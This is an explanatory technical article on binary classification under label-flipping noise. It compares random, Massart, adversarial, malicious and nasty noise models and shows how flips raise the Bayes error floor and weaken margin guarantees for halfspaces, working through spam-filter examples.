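# Label flipping under a fixed noise budget and the Bayes error floor

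## Classifiers, error rates and the main models of label flipping

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers usually train it on examples that each carry a label, the category somebody recorded for that example. Label noise is error in these labels. With two categories, the only possible error is a flip, where the label gives one category and the other is correct. Flips come from careless annotators and ambiguous cases, and sometimes from people who want the classifier to fail. They harm both training and evaluation, because engineers also use labelled examples to measure how well a classifier works.

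Suppose a company trains and tests a spam filter on messages its users have marked as spam or not spam, and 10% of the marks are wrong. On the test messages, the filter agrees with the marks 90% of the time. If users make mistakes at random, the filter may be perfect, because a filter that is right about every message still disagrees with the 10% of marks that are wrong. But suppose instead that newsletters make up 10% of the mail and users wrongly mark all of them as spam. A filter that copies this mistake, and also misjudges another 10% of the mail where the marks are right, scores 90% too, but its true accuracy is only 80%. The same test result is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%, and only knowledge of how the marks went wrong can narrow that range.

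### The Bayes classifier and the Bayes error rate

The theory treats each message as a random draw from a joint distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is the input and the label y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The distribution is determined by how often each input occurs and by q(x), the conditional probability that input x has label 1. The 0-1 error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a new draw. It counts a legitimate message marked as spam the same as a spam message that gets through.

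Someone who knew q exactly could still make mistakes. At a given x, predicting 1 goes wrong with probability 1 − q(x) and predicting 0 goes wrong with probability q(x), so the best choice is the likelier label. The rule that predicts 1 exactly when q(x) > 1/2 is the Bayes classifier. Its error at x is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the average over inputs is the Bayes error rate:

E[min(q(x), 1 − q(x))].

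More data cannot push any classifier below this number, since the formula already assumes complete knowledge of the distribution.

Suppose half of all mail is personal, with q = 0.02. Another 30% is bulk advertising with q = 0.95, and the last 20% is promotional mail from shops the user once bought from, with q = 0.6. The Bayes error rate is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.105, and most of it comes from the promotional fifth. Oddly, getting that fifth "wrong" costs little. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, write the extra error of any classifier as the average of |2q(x) − 1| over the inputs where it departs from the Bayes classifier, with zero elsewhere. A filter that lets all the promotional mail through pays 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 extra, for a total of 14.5%. (They write η(x) for what is q(x) here. In work on label noise η(x) usually means a flip probability,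 and readers who move between the two literatures should check which one they have in front of them.)

### Clean error and noisy error

Label flipping gives two joint distributions over the same inputs. One pairs each input with its clean label, the label before flipping, and the other pairs it with its noisy label, the one the learner sees. Each distribution has its own q, Bayes classifier and Bayes error rate. "The floor" on its own means the Bayes error rate of the noisy labels. Much of the theory assumes that the input fully determines the clean label, so the clean Bayes error rate is zero and the floor comes entirely from the flips. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, instead let the two clean classes overlap, so some inputs are ambiguous before any flipping.

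A classifier has a clean error, the probability that it disagrees with the clean label of a new input, and a noisy error, the probability that it disagrees with the noisy label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the first "risk" and the second "disagreement rate". They can differ by at most the share of labels flipped. If a classifier disagrees with an input's clean label, either it also disagrees with the noisy label or the label was flipped. The 80% in the spam example is what remains after subtracting 10% measured error and 10% wrong marks from 100%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, use the same step to turn a guarantee of η + ε on noisy error into one of 2η + ε on clean error.

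The clean and noisy errors are much more closely related when flips are random. If each mark is wrong with probability 10%, independently of everything else, a filter with a clean error of 10% has a noisy error of 18%. It disagrees with a mark when it is wrong and the mark is right (0.1 × 0.9) or when it is right and the mark is wrong (0.9 × 0.1). Under this kind of noise, a filter that agrees with 90% of the marks has a clean error of zero.

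Which error a learner should reduce depends on the goal. A company that wants to predict what its users will mark as spam cares about noisy error, while one that wants to stop spam cares about clean error. Low clean error can be impossible to guarantee, as Jabbari, Holte and Zilles show in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*. Two different clean rules sometimes produce identical noisy labels once the noise has acted on each. No number of examples can then tell the rules apart, and no learner can guarantee a clean error below half the share of inputs on which they differ. For example, if users mark every newsletter as spam, we can't tell from the marks whether newsletters are spam or the users are mistaken. Agnostic learning avoids this problem because its goal is only to find a rule that fits the noisy labels about as well as the best rule in some class.

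### Four noise models, from coin flips to replaced inputs

The mildest model of label flipping has no adversary. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced random classification noise, in which each randomly drawn input independently receives the wrong label with probability η. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from training data that include some smugglers whose stash was overlooked and some innocent travellers in whose bags someone else hid contraband. They require η < 1/2. At 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above 1/2 they support the opposite rule as well as they would support the true one at noise rate 1 − η. Angluin and Laird thought the model suited settings where a reliable process picks the examples and a separate, fallible one labels them. A noisy transmission line does not fit, because it corrupts the inputs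 as well.

Real annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, and a single flip rate cannot capture this. Under Massart noise, each input x has its own flip probability η(x), between 0 and a cap η below 1/2. The learner may know the cap but not the individual flip probabilities. Because η(x) is always below 1/2, the noisy label at each input is more likely to match the clean label than to differ from it. If the input determines the clean label, the Bayes classifier for the noisy data is therefore the clean rule.

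The name comes from the 2006 paper by Massart and Nédélec, but the model is older. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace it to Robert Sloan, who in 1988 described an equivalent version called malicious misclassification noise, and they find a very similar model in Vapnik's 1982 work. In his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*, Sloan placed this noise between the benign and malicious models that others had studied and showed that learners can tolerate a large amount of it.

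In Sloan's version, each example independently goes to an adversary with probability η. The adversary may flip the label or leave it alone, and all other examples keep their clean labels. Suppose a mail company sends a random 10% of its messages to a hostile annotator, who mislabels 60% of the business mail received and labels the personal mail correctly. Business mail then has a flip probability of 6% and personal mail 0%. The annotator can produce any flip probability η(x) up to the cap η by flipping a fraction η(x)/η of the copies of x received, but cannot exceed the cap because 90% of every kind of message never reaches the annotator.

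Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, use nearly this picture, with an agency that distributes labelling work at random among people, some of whom are untrustworthy. They note that the two descriptions match exactly only if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that its choices do not depend on the particular sample drawn. In Diochnos's version, the adversary may react to earlier examples, and the labelled examples are then no longer independent draws. A Massart adversary breaks algorithms that rely on a uniform noise rate, even though it can only remove flips compared with random noise at rate η.

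Adversarial label noise removes the cap on individual inputs and instead limits the total variation distance between the clean and noisy distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also describe this distance as the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing draws from the two distributions, that the two draws in a pair differ. Chatterji and Long require a distance of at most η and leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so clean and noisy examples can be paired to share every input and differ in the label with probability at most η.

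The adversary can use this entire budget on one kind of input. When users mark every newsletter as spam, for example, the flip probability is 1 on newsletters and 0 elsewhere. The overall flip rate is still 10%, but no Massart cap would allow a flip probability of 1.

When the noise leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, the distance equals the average gap between the clean q(x) and the noisy q(x). If the input determines the clean label, the distance is the share of labels flipped, so random and Massart noise with cap η are both special cases of adversarial label noise with budget η. If clean labels are uncertain, flips in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, among messages with a clean q of 0.6, random flipping at 10% changes one label in ten but moves q only to 0.58, a gap of 0.02.

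The fourth group of models lets the adversary replace inputs as well as labels. Blanc and colleagues call the direct extension TV noise. It keeps the limit on total variation distance but lets the input distribution change. Two older models describe the tampering example by example. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, each training example is selected independently with probability η, and the adversary may replace the selected examples with any inputs and labels. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. In the definition that Blanc and colleagues use, the number of corrupted examples follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, η), so about 100 out of 1,000 are corrupted at η = 10%. This adversary can delete the most informative examples, while the malicious one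 can corrupt only those selected at random.

A proof by Kearns and Li, retold by Diochnos, shows that controlling inputs gives an adversary more power. The proof uses only two inputs, u and v, where v appears a fraction ε of the time, and two candidate rules that agree on u and disagree on v. At every opportunity, a malicious adversary sends v with the wrong label. When the noise rate η is ε/(1 + ε), the learner sees v equally often with each label whichever rule is true, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess gives a clean error of ε. For ε = 10%, this takes a noise rate of about 9.1%. A Massart adversary with the same cap could not do this, because it cannot make v appear more often, and the right label would keep a ten-to-one majority there. Under adversarial label noise, a budget of 5% is enough, because the adversary can use all of it on v and flip half the labels there.

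The same η therefore buys very different things:

| Noise model | What η limits | Where the changes fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Every input: flip probability exactly η | By chance, evenly |
| Massart noise | Every input: flip probability at most η | The adversary may spare some inputs |
| Adversarial label noise | The total probability changed, with inputs kept | Anywhere, even all on one kind of input |
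| TV noise | The total probability changed, inputs included | Anywhere |
| Malicious noise | Each training example's chance of replacement | Chance picks the example, the adversary its replacement |
| Nasty noise | The count of training examples replaced, about ηn of n | The adversary picks after seeing the sample |

Blanc and colleagues judge a learner by its clean error on fresh inputs. The test labels in their setting contain no flips, so the true rule would make no errors, but the learner may be unable to find it. They note that under malicious and nasty noise, η is essentially a lower bound on the error that any learning algorithm can achieve. In the two-input example, this happens because two different rules fit the corrupted training data equally well. An adversary who can flip only a fixed number of training labels also leaves the test labels clean. Diochnos classes nasty noise as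 poisoning, because the adversary has a budget and picks its targets, and reserves the word "noise" for processes in which chance decides where tampering is possible.

### Halfspaces and the two meanings of "margin"

Many of the sharpest results concern halfspaces, a simple kind of classifier. A halfspace multiplies each feature of the input (in a spam filter, these might be word counts) by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The inputs where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the halfspace labels an input by the side it lies on.

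The margin γ of a halfspace is the smallest distance from its hyperplane to any input that can occur. If the inputs are scaled to length at most 1, the weight vector w has length 1 and the threshold is zero, then the distance from an input x to the hyperplane is |w · x|. Flipping labels doesn't move the inputs, so the clean halfspace keeps its margin however many labels the adversary flips.

Statisticians use "margin condition" for a restriction on q(x), not on distance. Massart and Nédélec require |2q(x) − 1| ≥ h at every input, which keeps q(x) away from 1/2. When the input determines the clean label, this is equivalent to the Massart cap, because q(x) is either η(x) or 1 − η(x). A cap of η then gives h = 1 − 2η, so a 10% cap gives h = 0.8. A weaker version, named after Alexandre Tsybakov, allows flip probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2 as long as the inputs that have them are rare enough.

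Either margin can be large while the other is tiny. Inputs far from the hyperplane whose labels flip 49% of the time have a wide geometric margin but h = 0.02, while inputs very close to the hyperplane whose labels never flip have h = 1 and almost no geometric margin. A large statistical margin makes the error fall faster as the training set grows. Massart and Nédélec study the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on n training examples, chosen from a class that contains the Bayes classifier and has VC dimension V, a measure of how rich the class is. With no condition on q, the rule's expected error above the floor is of order √(V/n) in the worst case. With a gap h larger than √(V/n), this falls to order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. For V = 100, n = 10,000 and h = 0.8, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.0125.

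## How flipped labels raise the lowest possible error

An input is hard to classify when q(x), the probability that its label is 1, is close to 1/2. Random flips push q(x) towards 1/2, which raises the error floor. An adversary who picks the flips can also push q(x) past 1/2 or away from it. The floor then rises by less than the budget or even falls.

### The rise at a single input

Let r(x) = min(q(x), 1 − q(x)) be the clean Bayes error at x, and suppose that the label of x flips with probability ρ(x), whatever the clean label is. A noisy label of 1 is either a clean 1 that survived or a clean 0 that flipped, so the noisy version of q is

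q̃ = (1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, rearrange this into q̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(q − 1/2). Flipping therefore shrinks the distance between q and 1/2 by the factor 1 − 2ρ. The Bayes error at an input is 1/2 minus this distance, so when ρ is at most 1/2 it becomes

1/2 − (1 − 2ρ)(1/2 − r) = r + ρ(1 − 2r).

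Counting mistakes gives the same result. The best prediction at x matches the clean label with probability 1 − r. Flips add ρ(1 − r) to the error rate by making correct predictions wrong and subtract ρr by making wrong predictions correct, so the error rate rises by ρ(1 − 2r). Every flip adds an error when the clean label is certain (r = 0), but flips don't change the error rate when both labels are equally likely (r = 1/2).

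When ρ exceeds 1/2, the opposite prediction becomes the best one. The Bayes error is then r + (1 − ρ)(1 − 2r), so flipping 90% of the labels at x raises it as much as flipping 10%.

Averaging over inputs gives the floor. With R* for the clean Bayes error rate, and flip probabilities of at most 1/2, it is R* + E[ρ(x)(1 − 2r(x))]. When every label flips with the same probability η, this simplifies to

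floor = η + (1 − 2η)R*.

The mail from the previous section has R* = 0.105. If users get 10% of their marks wrong at random, the Bayes error rises from 0.02 to 0.116 on personal mail, from 0.05 to 0.14 on bulk advertising, and only from 0.40 to 0.42 on promotional mail. The weighted average is 0.184, which equals 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.105. It rises by 0.079, less than the flip rate, because some flips make the label match a prediction that was wrong under the clean label.

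*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2020) gives a version of the formula for C classes and uses it when estimating the floor of real datasets. If each label is replaced with probability s by one drawn uniformly from all C classes, the floor becomes R* + s(1 − 1/C − R*). With two classes, the replacement differs from the original label half the time, so s = 2η and the formula reduces to the one above. With ten classes and R* = 0, replacing a tenth of the labels gives a floor of 0.09, since on average one replacement in ten matches the original label.

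### The most a budget can buy

Users may overlook a lot of spam and yet rarely mark a good message as spam. To cover such cases, let a clean 1 flip with probability ρ₁(x) and a clean 0 with probability ρ₀(x). Menon and colleagues' general formula is then

q̃ = (1 − ρ₁)q + ρ₀(1 − q),

and q can move in either direction. The Bayes error at x is still 1/2 − |q − 1/2|. By the triangle inequality, |q − 1/2| cannot change by more than q itself does, so the Bayes error at x changes by at most |q̃ − q|. Averaged over inputs that keep their distribution, |q̃ − q| is the total variation distance. Hence an adversary with a budget of η on total variation distance can raise the floor to R* + η at most.

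At a single input, the Bayes error rises by at most |q̃ − q|, and it rises by the full amount exactly when q̃ lies between q and 1/2 or equals 1/2. The average rise therefore reaches its maximum only if almost every q that changes moves towards 1/2 without crossing it.

The loss from other moves is easy to calculate. Let D be the total variation distance spent, and let W be the average distance that q travels away from 1/2, including any travel beyond 1/2 on the far side. Movement towards 1/2 raises the floor and movement away lowers it by the same amount, so

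floor = R* + D − 2W.

Suppose users miss 20% of spam at random and never mark a good message as spam. Then q falls by a fifth on all mail:

| Kind of mail | Share | Clean q | Noisy q | Clean Bayes error | Noisy Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Bulk advertising | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Promotional | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

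The users' flips amount to D = 0.083. If all of this noise had moved q towards 1/2, the floor would be 0.188. It is 0.176 because personal mail moved away from 1/2, which made it slightly easier to classify, and promotional mail crossed 1/2. The Bayes classifier for the noisy marks therefore lets promotional mail through, while the clean Bayes classifier blocks it. A message with a clean q of 0.625 would move to exactly 1/2. For this reason, Tsybakov's margin condition can hold for the clean labels and fail after asymmetric flips, as *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) points out.

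An adversary can even lower the floor by making the labels less accurate but easier to predict. If users wrongly mark a quarter of the non-spam promotional messages as spam, q on promotional mail rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the Bayes error on that mail falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

The floor also has a maximum of 1/2, which it reaches once every q is 1/2, so at most 1/2 − R* of the budget can be used effectively. For the mail, this limit is 0.395.

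### Fully spent, unspent and misspent budgets

Chatterji and Long consider an adversary that can change the data distribution by at most η in total variation distance. They remark informally that if the adversary "fully expends its noise budget", the lowest possible error is at least η, and they give flipping each label with probability η as an example. Five cases with η = 0.10 show when the remark holds. In the first four, the input determines the clean label, so R* = 0.

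| How the labels flip | Share of labels flipped | Floor | Clean error of a classifier that reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label with probability 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Half the labels on a fifth of inputs | 0.10 | 0.10 | Anywhere from 0 to 0.20 |
| All labels on a tenth of inputs | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each label with probability 0.10 on 5% of inputs, none elsewhere | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
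| Every label with probability 0.10, with R* = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Uniform flips are consistent with the remark, because the error floor is then η + (1 − 2η)R*, which is never below η. The remark also holds for any adversary who uses all of η to move q towards 1/2, since the floor is then R* + η. Both cases use the full budget in the sense the remark requires.

When the clean labels are certain, an input whose labels are flipped with probability ρ contributes min(ρ, 1 − ρ) to the error floor. This contribution peaks at ρ = 1/2, after which each further flip lowers the floor by as much as an earlier flip raised it. An adversary who wants to raise the floor by η must therefore spread the flips over at least a fraction 2η of the inputs. For example, the most concentrated way to raise the floor by 10 percentage points is to flip half the labels on a fifth of the inputs.

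The remark fails when users mark every newsletter as spam. They have used the whole budget of 0.10, but the floor is still zero because a filter that blocks newsletters predicts every mark correctly. Half of the budget raised the floor by moving q from 0 to 1/2, and the other half brought it back to zero by moving q from 1/2 to 1. The same can happen when the clean classes overlap, as in Chatterji and Long's model. Swapping the two labels throughout a region changes q to 1 − q there, which leaves the Bayes error at every input unchanged and the floor at R*.

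Chatterji and Long proved that a maximum-margin classifier can have a noisy error of at most η plus a small term. The counterexample does not contradict this upper bound, but it shows that η is not always the lowest possible noisy error. Whether a noisy error near η is nearly optimal depends on how the adversary distributed the label flips.

An adversary who wants to increase clean error has little reason to raise the floor. Relabelling the newsletters gives the Bayes classifier for the noisy data a clean error of 0.10. Flipping 51% of the labels on 19.6% of the inputs uses the same budget but makes the majority label wrong on all of those inputs. The Bayes classifier for the noisy data then has a clean error of 0.196, nearly twice as high, while the floor is 0.096.

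More data cannot make up for this kind of label noise. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study flips that may depend on both the input and the clean label. They prove that, in the worst case, any learner's error on clean labels exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times the average noise rate. Minimising mistakes on the noisy sample matches this bound up to a constant, so a better method using the same labels would gain little. They conclude that the learner needs some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

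In the fourth case, the adversary used only a small part of its noise budget. A Massart cap of 0.10 permits a flip rate of up to 0.10 on every input, but the adversary flipped at that rate on only 5% of inputs, so the overall flip rate and the error floor are both 0.005. Diakonikolas and colleagues write the floor as OPT = E[η(x)] ≤ η, where η is the cap, with equality only if the adversary flips at the full rate on almost every input.

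A learner who knows the cap may thus still not know the floor, and can need more data as a result. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider multiple sources of examples that share one Bayes classifier but have different floors. The learner knows a cap for each source and must produce a good classifier for each. It can aim for an error within ε of each source's cap or within ε of each source's floor. With a single source, the two goals need about the same amount of data. With many sources, the second goal requires on the order of √d/ε additional examples per source, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

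For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, aiming for the caps takes about 100 examples per source on top of the 100,000 needed to learn the shared rule. Aiming for the floors takes at least 1,000 per source. The learner uses the extra examples to check that a classifier is nearly optimal, because it isn't told what the optimum is.

In the last case, with R* = 0.05, random flips partly cancel each other. Changing 10% of the labels therefore shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of only η(1 − 2R*) = 0.09, which raises the error floor to 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. An adversary who flips only the likelier label at each input can change the same 10% of labels without any cancelling, and raise the floor to 0.15.

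### From noisy error to clean error

Under Massart noise, a short calculation connects the noisy error of any classifier h to the places where h disagrees with the true classifier f. If h(x) = f(x), then h disagrees with the noisy label only when the label flips, which has probability η(x). If h(x) ≠ f(x), then h disagrees with the noisy label only when the label does not flip, which has probability 1 − η(x). The difference between the two is 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over inputs gives

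noisy error of h = E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

where 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)} is 1 if h and f disagree at x and 0 otherwise. The term E[η(x)] is OPT, the floor, and it does not depend on h. The other term is zero if h = f and positive if h and f disagree on inputs of positive probability. A learner can therefore bring its clean error down to zero, at which point its noisy error is exactly OPT and can fall no further.

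Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, use this identity to bound the clean error. Since 1 − 2η(x) is at least 1 − 2η,

clean error ≤ (noisy error − OPT) / (1 − 2η).

If a classifier's noisy error is 0.008 above the floor, its clean error is at most 0.01 with a cap of 0.10 and at most 0.08 with a cap of 0.45. Menon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for uncertain clean labels, with the clean error replaced by its excess over R*.

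The factor 1 − 2η also affects how much data the learner needs. For halfspaces in d dimensions, a sample of order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) is enough to reduce the clean error to ε, and the 2020 paper notes that this is the best possible. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 15,600 examples at η = 0.10 and 250,000 at η = 0.40. These figures assume unlimited computing time, so they don't show whether the halfspace can be found efficiently.

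When the adversary uses less noise than the cap allows, a bound on noisy error that is set by the cap limits clean error less tightly. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a noisy error of at most 0.10 under a cap of 0.10. If the adversary flips every label with probability 0.10, the floor is also 0.10, so the clean error must be zero. If the adversary flips labels with that probability on only 5% of inputs, the floor is 0.005, and the classifier's noisy error can exceed it by 0.095. The classifier could be wrong about all of the noisy inputs, which adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to its noisy error, and about another 5.5% of inputs whose labels never flip, which adds 0.055. Its clean error would then be 0.105.

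If flip probabilities can approach 1/2, no constant like 1/(1 − 2η) works for all inputs. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020), in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, study Tsybakov noise, which requires inputs with flip probabilities near 1/2 to be rare. For small t, the probability that η(x) is at least 1/2 − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), where A and α are constants. If A = 1 and α = 1/2, this bound is t. A classifier whose noisy error is e above the floor can then be wrong on every input whose flip probability is within t of 1/2, and on at most e/(2t) of the rest. Choosing t = √(e/2) minimises the total and gives a clean error of at most √(2e). An excess of 0.0002 therefore guarantees only that clean error is at most 0.02, whereas under a Massart cap of 0.10 the same excess would guarantee at most 0.00025. Clean error still goes to zero as noisy error approaches the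 floor, but much more slowly than under a Massart cap.

A learner who knew every flip probability could undo the shrinkage. In Menon and colleagues' analysis, weighting each mistake by 1/(1 − 2η(x)) turns the noisy error into the clean error plus a constant. A mistake on an input with a 40% flip rate would count five times as much as a mistake on one whose label never flips. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a learner who receives the flip probability along with each label can efficiently get within ε of OPT for nearly every class that is efficiently learnable from clean data. They suggest that label noise is hard because the learner is uncertain about where it falls.

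### Why uniform flips preserve the ranking of classifiers

If every label flips with the same probability η, the factor 1 − 2η comes out of the average and the identity becomes

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) · clean error.

At η = 0.10, a clean error of 3% becomes a noisy error of 12.4%, and a clean error of 12% becomes 19.6%. The gap shrinks, but the better classifier still has the lower error. Diochnos, who credits the result to Angluin and Laird, notes that it holds even if no classifier in the class is perfect. It also holds when the clean labels are uncertain, because a random flip still makes right predictions wrong and wrong predictions right. For the clean Bayes classifier, the formula again gives η + (1 − 2η)R*.

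A learner can therefore ignore the noise and choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels, provided the sample is large enough to measure the smaller gaps. For a finite class H that contains the true rule, Diochnos proves that

2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough to get a clean error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 8,500 examples without noise, 13,200 at η = 0.10 and 212,000 at η = 0.40. Philip Laird later improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

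The learner can find a safe upper bound on η from the noisy data. The true rule has a noisy error of η and every other rule has at least that much, so the lowest noisy error in the class equals η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries the bounds 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time. It stops when some rule's measured error is far enough below the current bound. At η = 0.10, it needs at most two rounds, with high probability.

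Uneven flips can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, even under a Massart cap. Suppose one spam filter misclassifies only invoices, which make up 3% of mail, and another misclassifies only newsletters, which make up 12%. Newsletter labels flip 40% of the time, and all other labels are correct. The floor is 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048. The invoice mistakes add 0.03 to it and the newsletter mistakes add 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the filter with four times the clean error has the lower noisy error. The true rule would beat both, but if the learner's class contains only these two filters, more data will make it more likely to choose the worse one. Menon and colleagues note that the best linear classifier for the clean labels can differ from the best one for the noisy labels unless the Bayes classifier is in the class.

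This reversal is possible whenever flip rates differ. If one kind of input has a higher flip rate than another and is slightly more common, a classifier that is wrong only about the first kind has a higher clean error but a lower noisy error than one that is wrong only about the second. Only uniform flips preserve the ranking for every distribution of inputs and every pair of classifiers. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) argues for a similar converse with any number of classes c, in which uniform symmetric noise preserves the ranking at any rate below (c − 1)/c. With ten classes, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong, because the correct class is still the most common label if the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine.

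These results apply only to ordinary 0-1 error, which uses a threshold of 1/2. Menon and colleagues show that a threshold of t on the clean q corresponds to a threshold of t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t) on the noisy q, which depends on the flip rate unless t = 1/2. A company that especially wants to avoid losing good mail might block a message only if its clean q exceeds 0.9. The corresponding threshold on the noisy q is 0.82 where marks flip 10% of the time and 0.58 where they flip 40% of the time, so the company would need to know the flip rate of each kind of mail.

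## What a margin guarantees when some labels are flipped

If a halfspace separates spam from legitimate mail with a wide margin, a learner needs few clean examples to find a good filter, however many words the filter counts. Flipping some labels doesn't change the halfspace's margin on the clean labels, but that margin no longer guarantees a small error on the noisy labels, because no classifier's error on them can be below the Bayes error floor.

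### Clean labels and the Perceptron

With clean labels, learning a halfspace with margin γ to error ε takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε) examples, as Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) recall in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, whether the inputs have a thousand features or a million. The number of features d matters only when it is below 1/γ², in which case about d/ε examples are enough.

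The Perceptron, an algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, achieves this. Write the labels as y = +1 and y = −1. The algorithm starts with the weight vector w = 0, takes the examples one at a time and predicts the sign of w · x. After each mistake it adds yx to w. Let w* be the weight vector of the clean halfspace, with length 1. Two quantities limit the number of mistakes M:

- Each mistake raises w · w* by y(w* · x), which is at least γ. After M mistakes, w · w* is at least Mγ.
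- Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w · x) + |x|². The first term is never positive when the prediction was wrong, and |x| is at most 1, so after M mistakes the length of w is at most √M.

Since w · w* cannot exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ √M, and therefore M ≤ 1/γ².

At γ = 0.1 the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however long it runs. Over 10,000 fresh examples it is therefore wrong on at most 1%, so a weight vector picked at random from the run has an expected error of at most 1%.

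The guarantee does not depend on the input dimension because data with a wide margin can be projected into fewer dimensions. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis et al., 2025) mentions a random projection that reduces the inputs to about 1/γ² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The projection slightly changes each w* · x, but rarely by as much as γ, so nearly every input stays on the same side of the hyperplane. A halfspace with margin 0.1 is therefore about as hard to learn as one in 100 dimensions.

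The Perceptron's argument fails when some labels are flipped. A mistake on a flipped example lowers w · w*, by as much as 1 if the input lies far from the hyperplane, and making up for that can take 1/γ updates on unflipped examples. With F flipped examples, the same calculation limits the mistakes on unflipped examples only to about F/γ. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped and γ = 0.1, this limit is about 10,000, which is useless for a single pass because there are only 9,000 unflipped examples.

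### How the floor limits the training margin

Other guarantees apply to any distribution of inputs and labels, so they still hold after flipping. Chatterji and Long cite Vapnik (1995) and Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (1998) for the standard margin bounds. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) gives them in the form that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999. These bounds use the margin of a halfspace on a labelled example, y(w · x), which is negative if the halfspace gets the label wrong. Here g denotes a margin measured on the noisy training labels, to distinguish it from the margin γ of the clean halfspace.

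The *separation bound* covers a halfspace that fits all n training labels with margin at least g. With probability at least 1 − δ,

noisy error ≤ c · (ln²(n)/(g²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where c is a constant. The *soft-margin bound* allows exceptions:

noisy error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most g) + c · √(ln²(n)/(g²n) + ln(e/δ)/n).

Bartlett and Mendelson removed the ln²(n) from the soft-margin bound in 2002, which leaves a term of order 1/(g√n).

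Now suppose that the clean labels are certain and every label flips with probability η, so the floor is η. Suppose also that a halfspace interpolates the training data, meaning that it fits every training label, including the flipped ones. The separation bound applies to it, and a valid bound cannot be lower than the true noisy error, which is at least η. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/(g²n) must be at least η, so

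g² ≤ 1/(ηn).

For η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the training margin can be at most about 0.03 if we ignore logarithmic factors. Larsen and Schalburg's sharper bound replaces ln²(n) with ln(eg²n), and including that factor raises the limit to about 0.07. The clean halfspace might have a margin of 0.3 on the same inputs, but it does not fit the flipped labels. A classifier that does fit them must pass close to some inputs. For example, if two training inputs with opposite noisy labels are a distance r apart, no halfspace can fit both with a margin above r/2.

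This limit depends on the floor, not just on the number of flips. When users mark every newsletter as spam, the floor is zero, and a halfspace may fit all the marks with a wide margin.

Orthogonal inputs show how little a training margin can mean. Suppose the n training inputs have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. For any labels whatsoever, the weight vector

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/√n

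has length 1 and fits every label with margin exactly 1/√n. No halfspace does better, because the squares of the n distances add up to at most 1. With g = 1/√n, the term 1/(g²n) equals 1, so the separation bound only limits the noisy error to 1 or more. Better constants could not rescue it. If the inputs come from a large enough set of orthogonal vectors, a sample will almost always consist of n different ones, and it will have this margin even if the labels are coin tosses, for which every classifier has a noisy error of 1/2. A bound that depends only on n and the margin must therefore be at least 1/2 here.

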